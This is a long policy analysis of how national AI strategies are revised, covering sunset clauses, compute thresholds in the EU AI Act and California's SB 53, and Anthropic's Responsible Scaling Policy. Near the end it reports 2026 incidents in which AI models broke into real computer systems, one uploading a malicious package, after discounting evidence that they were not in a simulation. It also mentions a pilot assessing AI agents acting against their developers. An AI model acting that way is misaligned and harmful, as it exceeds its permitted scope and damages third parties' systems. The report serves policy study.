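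The two cases differ mainly in what the reviewers had to do before they could decide. For each pollutant, EPA scientists publish an assessment of the new evidence, outside advisers comment on it in public, and the head of the agency has to explain the decision. In 2020 the agency kept its limit for fine particles, although its own staff had written that the evidence called the limit into question. The next administration reopened the decision and tightened the limit in 2024. It could move that quickly partly because the staff had already put their objections in writing. The American AI law does not require a public assessment of what has changed since the last plan.

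A clause in an AI strategy could easily copy this. Ministers could promise to publish, by a set date, a list of the current text's assumptions about AI and say which still hold, instead of promising to "review the strategy every two years". They could still decide to change nothing, but readers would have seen the list. The clause would also show who was responsible, which the Hungarian arrangement failed to do once the ministry had changed.

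Shorter intervals are not always better. If a full revision takes a ministry six months, a yearly cycle keeps it drafting half the time, and tired officials are likely to produce the routine revisions that the sceptics predict. The Japanese cabinet's yearly plan could show whether this happens. If the second and third versions differ from the first mainly in their dates, a year is too short for the staff who revise it.

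### Updates between reviews

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. About a hundred experts write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a panel of advisers nominated by some 30 countries. They published the first full edition in January 2025 and planned to publish yearly, but soon judged that a year between editions was too long. In October 2025 they published a short "key update" on capabilities and risks, prompted largely by the progress of reasoning models, and in November another on safeguards. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

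Using the formula from the section on lags, the time between editions would have added an estimated six months or so to the average age of the report's information without the updates, and added a little over three months with them. Spacing the two updates evenly would have cut this to two months, since most of the delay came from the eight and a half months before the October update. These are best-case figures, because each update covered only part of the subject, and a reader interested in safeguards still had to wait until November.

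The experts could work this fast because they revise findings, which no minister has to agree to. A national strategy also contains budgets and divisions of responsibility, which a cabinet has to negotiate. So governments can copy this kind of update only for the factual parts of a strategy, such as its description of risks. The public AI safety institutes in Britain, Canada and Singapore already employ people who could write such updates. A small country without an institute could use the international report itself. Its ministry would only need to add a few pages on what the findings mean at home and name in advance the official who must write them.

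## What sunset clauses and end dates do

Many national AI strategies have an end date, such as "2024–2027" or "until 2030". These dates are not sunset clauses, and the difference becomes clear once they have passed.

A sunset clause ends a law's legal force, but a strategy can stay in use after its end date. If an Act says it "ceases to have effect on 31 December 2027", then from 1 January 2028 nobody has to obey it and agencies have no authority to enforce it. If a cabinet adopts an AI strategy for 2024–2027 and writes no successor, ministries can continue the same projects after 2027 for as long as they have money, and anyone who asks about the government's AI policy will still get the old document.

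No national AI strategy is known to have a true sunset clause. This is weak evidence that none does, since there seems to be no survey of the legal texts. Still, it is plausible that none does, because few strategies have any legal force to end. The OECD's Policy Navigator records a strategy's end year but not whether the strategy loses its force then. Poland's strategy clearly has no such clause, because the draft of its successor needs a line to end the legal force of the 2020 resolution. The closest case is the US National AI Initiative, the programme that coordinates federal work on AI, which Congress gave a ten-year term.

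### Estonia, Slovenia and Romania

Estonia has used short plans the longest. Its cabinet adopted a plan for 2019–2021 on 25 July 2019, according to the OECD's entry *National AI Strategy 1.0* (2025), and the government followed it with plans for 2022–2023 and 2024–2026. According to the latest plan, *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026*, led by the economics ministry (Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium), officials chose a three-year term so they could react faster and more flexibly in a field that changes quickly.

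The short term helped when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because the 2022–2023 plan had only 13 months left. A five-year plan from 2022 would have run until the end of 2026. The next plan covers generative AI, which officials saw as a source of innovation, but one whose misuse they would have to continually monitor and limit. Writing a new plan also made officials collect new evidence, so they surveyed 2,150 residents about their hopes and fears and interviewed 220 specialists and other interested people.

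However, the National Audit Office of Estonia found that new plans did not always contain new information. It reported in its *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) that the ministry had prepared no implementation reports on any of the plans. The OECD lists the 2022–2023 plan as evaluated, with results that are not public. Both can be true if officials assessed the plan internally, but outsiders cannot learn from that assessment.

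The auditors also found that officials had moved unfinished work from one plan to the next. In the 2022–2023 plan, officials promised a roadmap for shared AI infrastructure by September 2023. In the 2024–2026 plan, they postponed it by a year, and it still did not exist when the auditors reported in May 2025. In the newer plan, officials cited 130 public-sector AI projects as a strength. The auditors found that the ministry had not updated its list of about 130 AI tools for two to three years, that agencies had stopped using some of them, and that specialists doubted whether many were AI. The 48 organisations that answered the auditors' survey were actively using fewer than 30.

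On 27 January 2026, eleven months before Estonia's last AI plan was due to end, Prime Minister Kristen Michal launched a national AI programme with leading entrepreneurs. It starts with education, health care and security (Government of Estonia, *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs*, 2026).

Slovenia's AI programme reached its end date before the government adopted a successor. The cabinet approved the programme, which covered the period to 2025, on 27 May 2021 (Government of Slovenia, *National Programme to Promote the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Officials accepted comments on a draft successor until 18 December 2025, according to a notice from the communications regulator (AKOS, *Public hearing on the proposal for the National Programme for Artificial Intelligence*). The cabinet adopted the new strategy on 5 March 2026,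 about nine weeks after the old programme's final year ended (Government of Slovenia, *193rd regular session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia*, 2026).

The gap probably did little harm, because funding continued after 31 December 2025. The OECD reports an official estimate of €112.7 million in AI investment from 2021 to 2026, of which €65.3 million, or 58 percent, came from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. Governments had until the end of August 2026 to meet the fund's conditions, and that deadline may have mattered more to Slovenian officials than the year in the programme's title.

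*NSAI 2030*, the Government of Slovenia's new strategy, calls for the country to "move beyond rigid strategic cycles". It replaces the single five-year programme with a strategy to 2030, a full review in 2028 and separate action plans that officials can update more often. The first action plan was due within nine months of adoption, by 5 December 2026. Until it comes out, the strategy sets goals without a timetable or a budget for specific measures. Officials also revived an observatory to monitor AI's development, which had been a goal of the 2021 programme. They admitted that poor assessment structures and disconnected data made it hard to measure that programme's effects.

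Romania adopted its first AI strategy in 2024, with a four-year term running through 2027. If Romania keeps to that term, officials will need to start on a successor during 2027.

### Whether a short period brings earlier revision

Governments with short plans have usually replaced them close to the end date. The table compares five completed short plans in the EU with three strategies that run to 2030.

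| Strategy | End year | Next version | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2019 | 2021 | Plan for 2022–2023, dated 2021 by the OECD | On time |
| Estonia, 2022–2023 | 2023 | Plan for 2024–2026, published in 2024 | Within a year of the end date |
| France, first phase | 2022 | Second phase, 2022 | On time |
| France, second phase | 2025 | Third phase, announced in February 2025 | Ten months early |
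| Slovenia, 2021 | 2025 | Strategy to 2030, March 2026 | Two months late |
| Austria, 2021 | 2030 | Implementation plan, 2024 | About six years early |
| Hungary, 2020 | 2030 | Renewed strategy, September 2025 | About five years early |
| Portugal, 2019 | 2030 | Agenda for 2026–2030, January 2026 | Almost five years early |

The governments with short plans revised them after two to five years. Those with strategies to 2030 revised them after three to seven years, except Malta, which had no adopted revision on record after more than six. An end date about a decade away evidently does not set the timing of a revision, since all three governments in the table with such a date revised their strategies years before it.

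These cases support short periods, but they are few, and the cause could run the other way. A government that intends to revise often will naturally choose a short period. The period also has to be shorter than the usual interval to make a difference. Slovenia's five-year programme led to a revision after five calendar years, exactly the EU median. (Slovenia's revision also removes the remaining doubt about that median, which could have been six if the country had not revised by the end of 2026.)

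Money is another possible cause. Each phase of France's strategy had its own budget, and most Slovenian funding had an EU deadline. In Estonia, EU grants pay for most new AI tools in government but usually not for maintaining them. If an agency cannot find its own money for maintenance, the tool stagnates, even if the next national plan still lists it as a success.

### The argument for laws that expire

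Legal scholars developed the theory of sunset clauses for laws, where expiry has greater consequences than it does for strategies. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) starts from the point that opponents of a permanent law have to win a vote to repeal it, while opponents of a temporary law only have to block its renewal.

The idea dates back at least to 1787, when Alexander Hamilton defended the rule in the US Constitution that Congress may fund the army for at most two years at a time. He argued that legislators would have to debate the need for an army at least that often, and that the opposition would use these debates to alert the public.

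Gersen gives three reasons why expiry could lead to better decisions:

- Legislators know more at the renewal than they did when they passed the law, so they can correct mistakes.
- People tend to overestimate a new and frightening risk. A temporary law lets legislators act at once and decide on a permanent policy after the alarm has faded.
- Companies often know more than legislators about the activity in question. If they have to come back for a renewal, legislators can punish them for having misled them the first time.

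All three reasons seem to apply to AI. But Gersen adds that the benefit depends on how likely the original decision was to be wrong. If a law was right, its expiry creates more work for legislators and gives opponents a chance to block its renewal. The benefit also disappears if legislators examine a law less carefully because it is temporary.

The length of the term also affects when a law is reconsidered. Gersen expects opponents of a three-year law to wait for it to expire rather than try to repeal it, but expects everyone to treat a law with a distant expiry date as permanent until that date is close.

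Sofia Ranchordás, a scholar of law and technology, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). A sunset clause ends a rule that applies generally. An experimental law applies a rule to a limited group for a limited time, so that officials can compare the results before deciding whether to extend it. Ranchordás sees both as ways for law to keep up with new technology, provided that legislators evaluate the results. Experimental laws are easier to evaluate because they leave a comparison group. When a rule covers everyone, officials can only compare the years before and after it, and with AI much else will have changed in between.

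Sunset clauses might also help a law to pass, because opponents know they will get another chance to defeat it. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested this on 1,639 American adults in autumn 2019. Each participant read one of 18 versions of a proposed law, which varied by subject (drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid), political slant (three options), and ending (no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation). Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to back conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to back liberal ones. Legislators bargaining over real bills may behave differently from members of the public reading short descriptions.

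### Utah's one-year AI law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act is one of the few AI laws to have reached its expiry date. It took effect on 1 May 2024 and required people in licensed occupations, such as psychologists and accountants, to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. It also created an office that can sign temporary agreements with companies, relaxing certain rules while they test an AI product. The act therefore combined a sunset clause with the kind of experiment that Ranchordás describes.

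Utah legislators originally gave the act about a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* gives the original repeal date as 7 May 2025, and the National Law Review gives 1 May. According to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025), a senator introduced a bill to extend the act on 24 February 2025, and the bill became law on 25 March. That was five or six weeks before the act would have lapsed. The Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) gives the new date as 1 July 2027.

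The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) only replaced the old end date with a later one. The policy changes came in a separate bill from the same session, S.B. 226, which set new disclosure rules for generative AI in consumer transactions and regulated services, protected companies that make certain disclosures, and gave the state's consumer protection division power to write and enforce rules. The new disclosure duty is narrower than the old one. A business has to disclose its use of AI when a customer clearly asks, and licensed professionals have to volunteer it only in high-risk situations, such as giving medical or financial advice.

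This looks like the kind of correction Gersen's theory predicts, but the act had been in effect for less than ten months when legislators introduced the extension. Businesses had time to complain in the first year, but legislators could hardly have learned whether disclosure had protected anyone. The longer second term should give them better evidence. Utah's legislature holds its regular session from January to early March, so if it has not already moved the date, the 2027 session will be its last regular session in which to do so.

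A sunset clause covers only the provisions it names. The repeal date for Utah's AI Policy Act applies to one chapter of the state code. In 2025 legislators put new rules on mental health chatbots in a separate act, outside that chapter, so those rules will stay in force even if the AI Policy Act expires.

### The ten-year term of the American initiative

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 and ends the initiative ten years later, on 1 January 2031. The act ties the duties of the initiative's office and its committee of federal agencies to the initiative, so both would then lose most of their purpose, including the duty to update the research plan.

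The date has had no visible effect so far. President Trump revoked President Biden's order and published a new action plan in 2025 without needing Congress to renew or amend the act. This fits Gersen's point about distant dates. Congress could also go until 2030 without having to consider whether a programme it designed before ChatGPT still suits newer AI systems.

The act also authorised specific sums for AI research at several agencies, including the National Science Foundation, but only up to the 2025 budget year, which has ended. In principle, agencies need a new authorisation after that, but Congress often keeps funding programmes whose authorisations have expired. The Congressional Budget Office put this spending at more than $500 billion for 2024. Legislators don't have to reconsider a programme if they can ignore its deadline without consequence, and the end year of a national AI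 strategy is just as easy to ignore.

### What happens at the deadline in other fields

Critics of sunset clauses doubt that legislators make good use of the chance to review a law before it expires. Kysar (2011) argues that the clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Experience in the United States suggests several ways the clauses can fail to work as intended.

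| Law | Term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain assault weapons (1994) | 10 years | Lapsed in 2004 |
| Surveillance powers in the Patriot Act (2001) | 4 years | Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in 2006 and extended the other two |
| Income tax cuts for individuals (2017) | 8 years | Congress made most of them permanent in July 2025, before they expired |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | 10 years | Lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later |

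These cases are well known, so they cannot give a typical rate of renewal. Texas has a longer record, because since the late 1970s its legislators have had to renew most state agencies about every 12 years, after a review by a commission. In several hundred reviews they have abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged about 50 more into others, so the great majority survived. Legislators often change an agency's powers when they renew it, so the high survival rate does not prove that the reviews were a formality. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the threat of expiry as a bargaining tool that gives legislators influence over what an agency does.

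Thirty-six states adopted general sunset laws, mostly in the late 1970s, but only 22 still used them by 1992. Gersen reports that the reviews took agencies and legislative committees a lot of time, and that their benefits seemed few or uncertain.

Legislators can set an expiry date without intending the law to expire, as they did with the 2017 tax cuts. Underhill and Ayres report that the expiry dates lowered the law's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said a later Congress would probably extend the cuts, and one did. A government could likewise call an unpopular AI rule temporary and then routinely renew it.

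Lobbying is another risk, and Gersen's analysis shows why. Suppose a law is worth v a year to a company, and the company values money a year from now at a fraction δ of money today. If nobody ever repeals it, a permanent law is worth v/(1 − δ) to the company. A law that lasts n years and is never renewed is worth

v × (1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ)

If a law is worth v a year to a company and the yearly discount factor δ is 0.95, a permanent law is worth 20v and a ten-year law about 8v. Companies should therefore be willing to spend less on lobbying for a temporary law. But they have to lobby again at each renewal, and Gersen notes that legislators may gain more from a series of short deals than from one long one. In AI, the largest developers can afford to lobby every few years, while the people a rule protects may not know it is about to expire.

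Expiry can also leave an unintended gap in protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, had support in both parties but lapsed during a government shutdown. For six weeks, companies that shared such information had less legal protection. A lapse in a law on AI incidents could be worse, since developers might stop reporting dangerous behaviour in their models when officials most needed to hear about it.

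Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises an analysis of American states which suggests that sunset laws work best when legislators might really let a law lapse and have to actively choose whether to renew it. Otherwise, the dates become "symbolic deadlines". Legislators are least likely to let an AI rule lapse when it protects the public from serious harm, so the threat of expiry is weakest for the rules that matter most.

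Early warning reduces the risk that a rule or strategy expires before its replacement is ready. Most Australian federal regulations expire about ten years after the government registers them, and the Attorney-General gives parliament a list of expiring regulations 18 months before they are due to end. If a replacement is not ready, the Attorney-General can postpone the expiry for a limited time. A government with a fixed-term AI strategy could start work 18 months before the end date without any sunset clause. That is enough time for a ministry to assess the old strategy, consult the public and draft the new one. If Slovenia had begun its consultation even six months earlier, it could probably have adopted its new strategy before the old programme's last year ended.

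## Capability triggers in laws, company policies and strategies

With a capability trigger, a government would start revising its strategy when AI capabilities change, rather than at a set time such as 18 months before the strategy ends. No national AI strategy published between 2023 and 2026 appears to contain such a trigger.

Governments that have said when they will next review their strategies have given dates. Slovenia plans a full review in 2028, and Hungary and Japan promised yearly reviews. Canada and Singapore promised to keep reviewing their strategies but named no event that would start a review.

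Nobody has published a check of all 95 countries' strategies for capability triggers, so one may exist unnoticed, most likely in a strategy with no English version. The OECD's Navigator has no field for triggers, and studies that compare strategies usually score themes such as ethics or growth. Still, a government that adopted the first such trigger would probably have publicized it.

Two government promises came close to setting capability triggers. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which the risks of advanced AI would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the closing statement there set no thresholds. In February 2024, British ministers wrote that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once governments understood the risks better,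 but they did not say how anyone would know when that condition was met.

Several governments already have staff who could judge when a capability trigger has been met. Slovenia has revived its AI observatory, and Britain, Canada and Singapore run institutes that test advanced models. But no minister has to reopen a strategy because of what these bodies find.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have gone further than the officials who write strategies. Several laws place duties on developers who use more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, to train an AI model. Developers know this number in advance and can measure it easily, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists.

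Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

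The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a regulation that it writes itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object in time. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. But legislators set no date and no test for when a change becomes necessary.

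There is no record of a change so far. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, and that it had not committed to doing so. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), a regulation meant to simplify how the Act works, so the amended text is the best place to check the current figure.

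California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, 10^26. Developers above it must publish a basic report on each model they release. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

Only the state legislature can change California's threshold. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions, but legislators removed that power, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If legislators adopt the first recommendation in their 2027 session, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

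President Biden's 2023 executive order used a third method. Its 10^26 figure applied only until the commerce secretary wrote a better definition, which the secretary was then supposed to update regularly.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of FLOP | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who can change it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The legislature, with yearly advice | The commerce secretary |
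| Deadline for a change | None | None, but advice is due every year | None |
| Outcome by December 2026 | No change on record | No change on record | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

### How a fixed number drifts

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If a model with a given ability needs C₀ operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years it needs

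C(t) = C₀ / aᵗ

If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, the EU's threshold, would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. That is roughly a ninth of the threshold, so a developer could build an equally able model without notifying anyone, even though the law had not changed.

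The speed of the drift depends heavily on a, and estimates of a vary widely. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is ln 10 / ln a, which gives:

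| Improvement in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 16 months | 4.4 years |
| 3 times a year | 2.1 years |
| 60 times a year | Under 7 months |

A legislature could keep up with the slowest of these rates by changing the number every few years, but at the fastest rate a Californian recommendation would be out of date long before it became law.

It is less clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. *The Closing Window* argues that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below a threshold, it must come down. Bertuzzi describes the opposite problem in Europe, where tens of models were about to pass a threshold chosen in 2023. A law that aims to cover only the most advanced models would need a higher one. If the computing used for the leading models grows fourfold a year while the computing needed for a fixed ability falls to a third, a threshold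 meant to track the leading models would have to rise fourfold each year, while one meant to track a fixed ability would have to fall to a third.

| Years after the law | Number that tracks the original ability | Number that tracks the leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

After three years, the two numbers differ by a factor of more than 1,700. Legislators who require a threshold to be kept up to date without saying what it should track leave the main decision to whoever updates it.

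Researchers who propose international limits on AI training disagree about where those limits should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a number. Those four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

Developers can also raise a model's abilities without much more training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways: letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, training a smaller model on a stronger one's output, and fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it originally. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from the computing they use while they run, but *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the laws that use compute thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to that computing.

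### Why a rough number can still be useful

Defenders of compute thresholds answer that a threshold only has to identify models for closer study, just as a doctor may test every patient over 50 for a disease without believing that age causes it. Some defenders cited in *Beyond Training* accept that regulators also need capability tests and monitoring after release.

This defence suits the EU better than California. In the EU the number creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can add models below it. In California, a model below the number is not covered, however dangerous it is, until the legislature acts. Even in the EU, somebody has to notice a model before the Commission can add it, and models from small developers who never reach 10^25 are the most likely to go unnoticed.

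Capability tests could also help to set the next compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an expert panel use them to adjust the threshold. If the panel found that models trained with 10^24 FLOP could now do what worried legislators about models trained with 10^25, it would have a reason to lower the threshold and an idea of how far. The method requires recent models of several sizes to test, and developers who are willing to provide them.

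California uses the amount of computing to decide which companies its law covers, but lets those companies decide which capabilities matter. A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly recorded amendments requiring developers to state their own capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeds them. The final law kept the requirement that large developers describe such thresholds.

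### Thresholds in company safety policies

These policies are based on if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky described for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" ability, such as helping people without expert knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction, and decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability would need. Developers avoid the cost of these safeguards for models without the ability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six such abilities.

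The most detailed working example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Of its four thresholds, only the one for AI that automates research mattered in 2026. The other three cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, and AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work.

A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. "Dramatic acceleration" also crosses it, under two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling.

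Doubling the pace of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the pace, because progress also depends on computing power.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its critical development work, systematically test its models' behaviour, and publish risk reports every three to six months that an outside expert reviews. If staff conclude that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than the company has already analysed publicly, they must publish an analysis within 30 days.

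Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI. Semafor reported that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. The company now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It still makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. For example, if Anthropic has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

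Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It has revised the policy about every four months on average, whereas the median EU government takes five years to revise its strategy for the first time. A company can revise its policy this quickly because it needs only its own board's approval, but this also lets it weaken a promise just before keeping it becomes burdensome.

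### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Outsiders had questioned Anthropic's judgement on this threshold for months. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. Among other faults, a staff survey used as evidence had a small sample and loosely framed questions.

The August report had a different weakness. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and staff wrote that they had plausibly passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the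 catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment of the company's speed three days later. The next day, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen its redacted parts. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

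The word "expect" was therefore decisive. If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic could have kept arguing about whether 1.97 counted as a doubling. A trigger based on expectation lets a company act before the evidence is complete, which is the purpose of an early warning, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because the forecast rests on private data about unreleased models. This was a small problem here because the company's forecast and METR's measurement supported the same conclusion.

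On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training its own next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law. The policy's measures for the research threshold include no such wait, so the trigger did not require it. But the announcement came 20 days after the declaration, and the company would have found it awkward to do nothing when it had just told investors it had passed the threshold.

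In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that a domestic slowdown cannot make the risk very small, because reducing it that far would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China.

### What a government would need

An effective capability trigger for a national AI strategy needs a measure, someone with the access to apply it, a duty to act and a deadline. Existing arrangements have some of these.

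| | Measure | Who measures | Duty to act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or equivalent capabilities | Developers, with the Commission able to intervene | On developers; the Commission must update the number "when necessary" | Two weeks for developers, none for the update |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Developers | On developers; legislators may ignore the advice | Yearly for the advice, none for legislators |
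| Anthropic's policy | Doubled rate of progress, among others | Anthropic, with outside review | On the company | 30 days, or three to six months |
| National AI strategies | None | Safety institutes in a few countries | None | Calendar dates, where there are any |

The measure is the hardest part of a trigger to write, because benchmarks become outdated as AI improves. A strategy written in early 2025 could have promised a review when METR's task-length measure reached, say, 40 hours. By May 2026, METR could no longer measure reliably above 16 hours, so the review might never have started. It is safer for a strategy to name a body and the question it should answer than to name a test and a score. For example, ministers could ask their safety institute to report when AI agents can break into defended computer systems without human help, and let the institute choose the tests.

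So far, evaluators have mostly had access to AI companies because the companies agreed to it, not because the law required it, so a company can refuse the next request. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Small countries have even less leverage to get access, but their strategies could rely on findings published by the British institute or another government's institute.

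Anthropic has proposed legal duties for AI companies in the United States. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient". According to The Decoder, the company's June 2026 framework would require a risk report at least every six months, a report on serious security incidents within 15 days, and an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. The government could also block risky models. The reports would give officials the evidence they need to judge whether a strategy trigger has been met.

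The duty to act should fall on a named minister and stay modest, or ministers will avoid adopting it. A clause could read: *If the AI safety institute reports that an AI system has an ability on the attached list, the minister for digital affairs shall state within 60 days which parts of this strategy no longer hold, and publish revised text within eight months of the report.*

Amodei, in an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. A time limit might speed up their response. A government that revises its strategy every five years and drafts for six months takes an average of three years to respond to a change in AI. Under the clause above, it would take eight months, plus the time the institute needed to notice the change.

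### 2026 as a test without triggers

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic reported four cases between 30 July and 9 September. According to the company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

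CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in another incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

No strategy contained a trigger for such an event. If one had, its government would now be drafting a revision. The responses therefore show what governments do without a trigger.

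| Date in 2026 | Response | What it was | Changed a strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | The United States announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China | New diplomatic arrangement | No |
| 3 November | China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards | Statement of plans | No |
| 30 November | Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI | Statement, with a new cabinet committee | No |

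The American announcement, which Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), was the quickest and created something officials can use. When the two presidents met again in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

China's announcement, reported by ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026), could lead to the largest change because it concerns binding rules. But China has only promised faster legislation, and its 2017 plan and 2025 guidelines are unchanged.

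Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks, and plans to pursue it during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). He will chair the cabinet committee. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026).

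The break-ins may not have caused any of these responses. Burnham mainly warned about AI that improves itself without human direction, which fits the November news about Anthropic's research at least as well as the break-ins. China's planners were already preparing the next five-year plan.

The missing strategy changes also cannot count as a failure yet, since officials usually need six months or more to draft a strategy. In the EU, Cyprus adopted a new strategy on 10 November, but the break-ins did not prompt it, because the update had begun by the end of 2024. By December, a trigger would have added a public deadline. Without one, nobody can say whether the British, American or Chinese government is late in revising its strategy.

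### Missed jumps, private evidence and gaming

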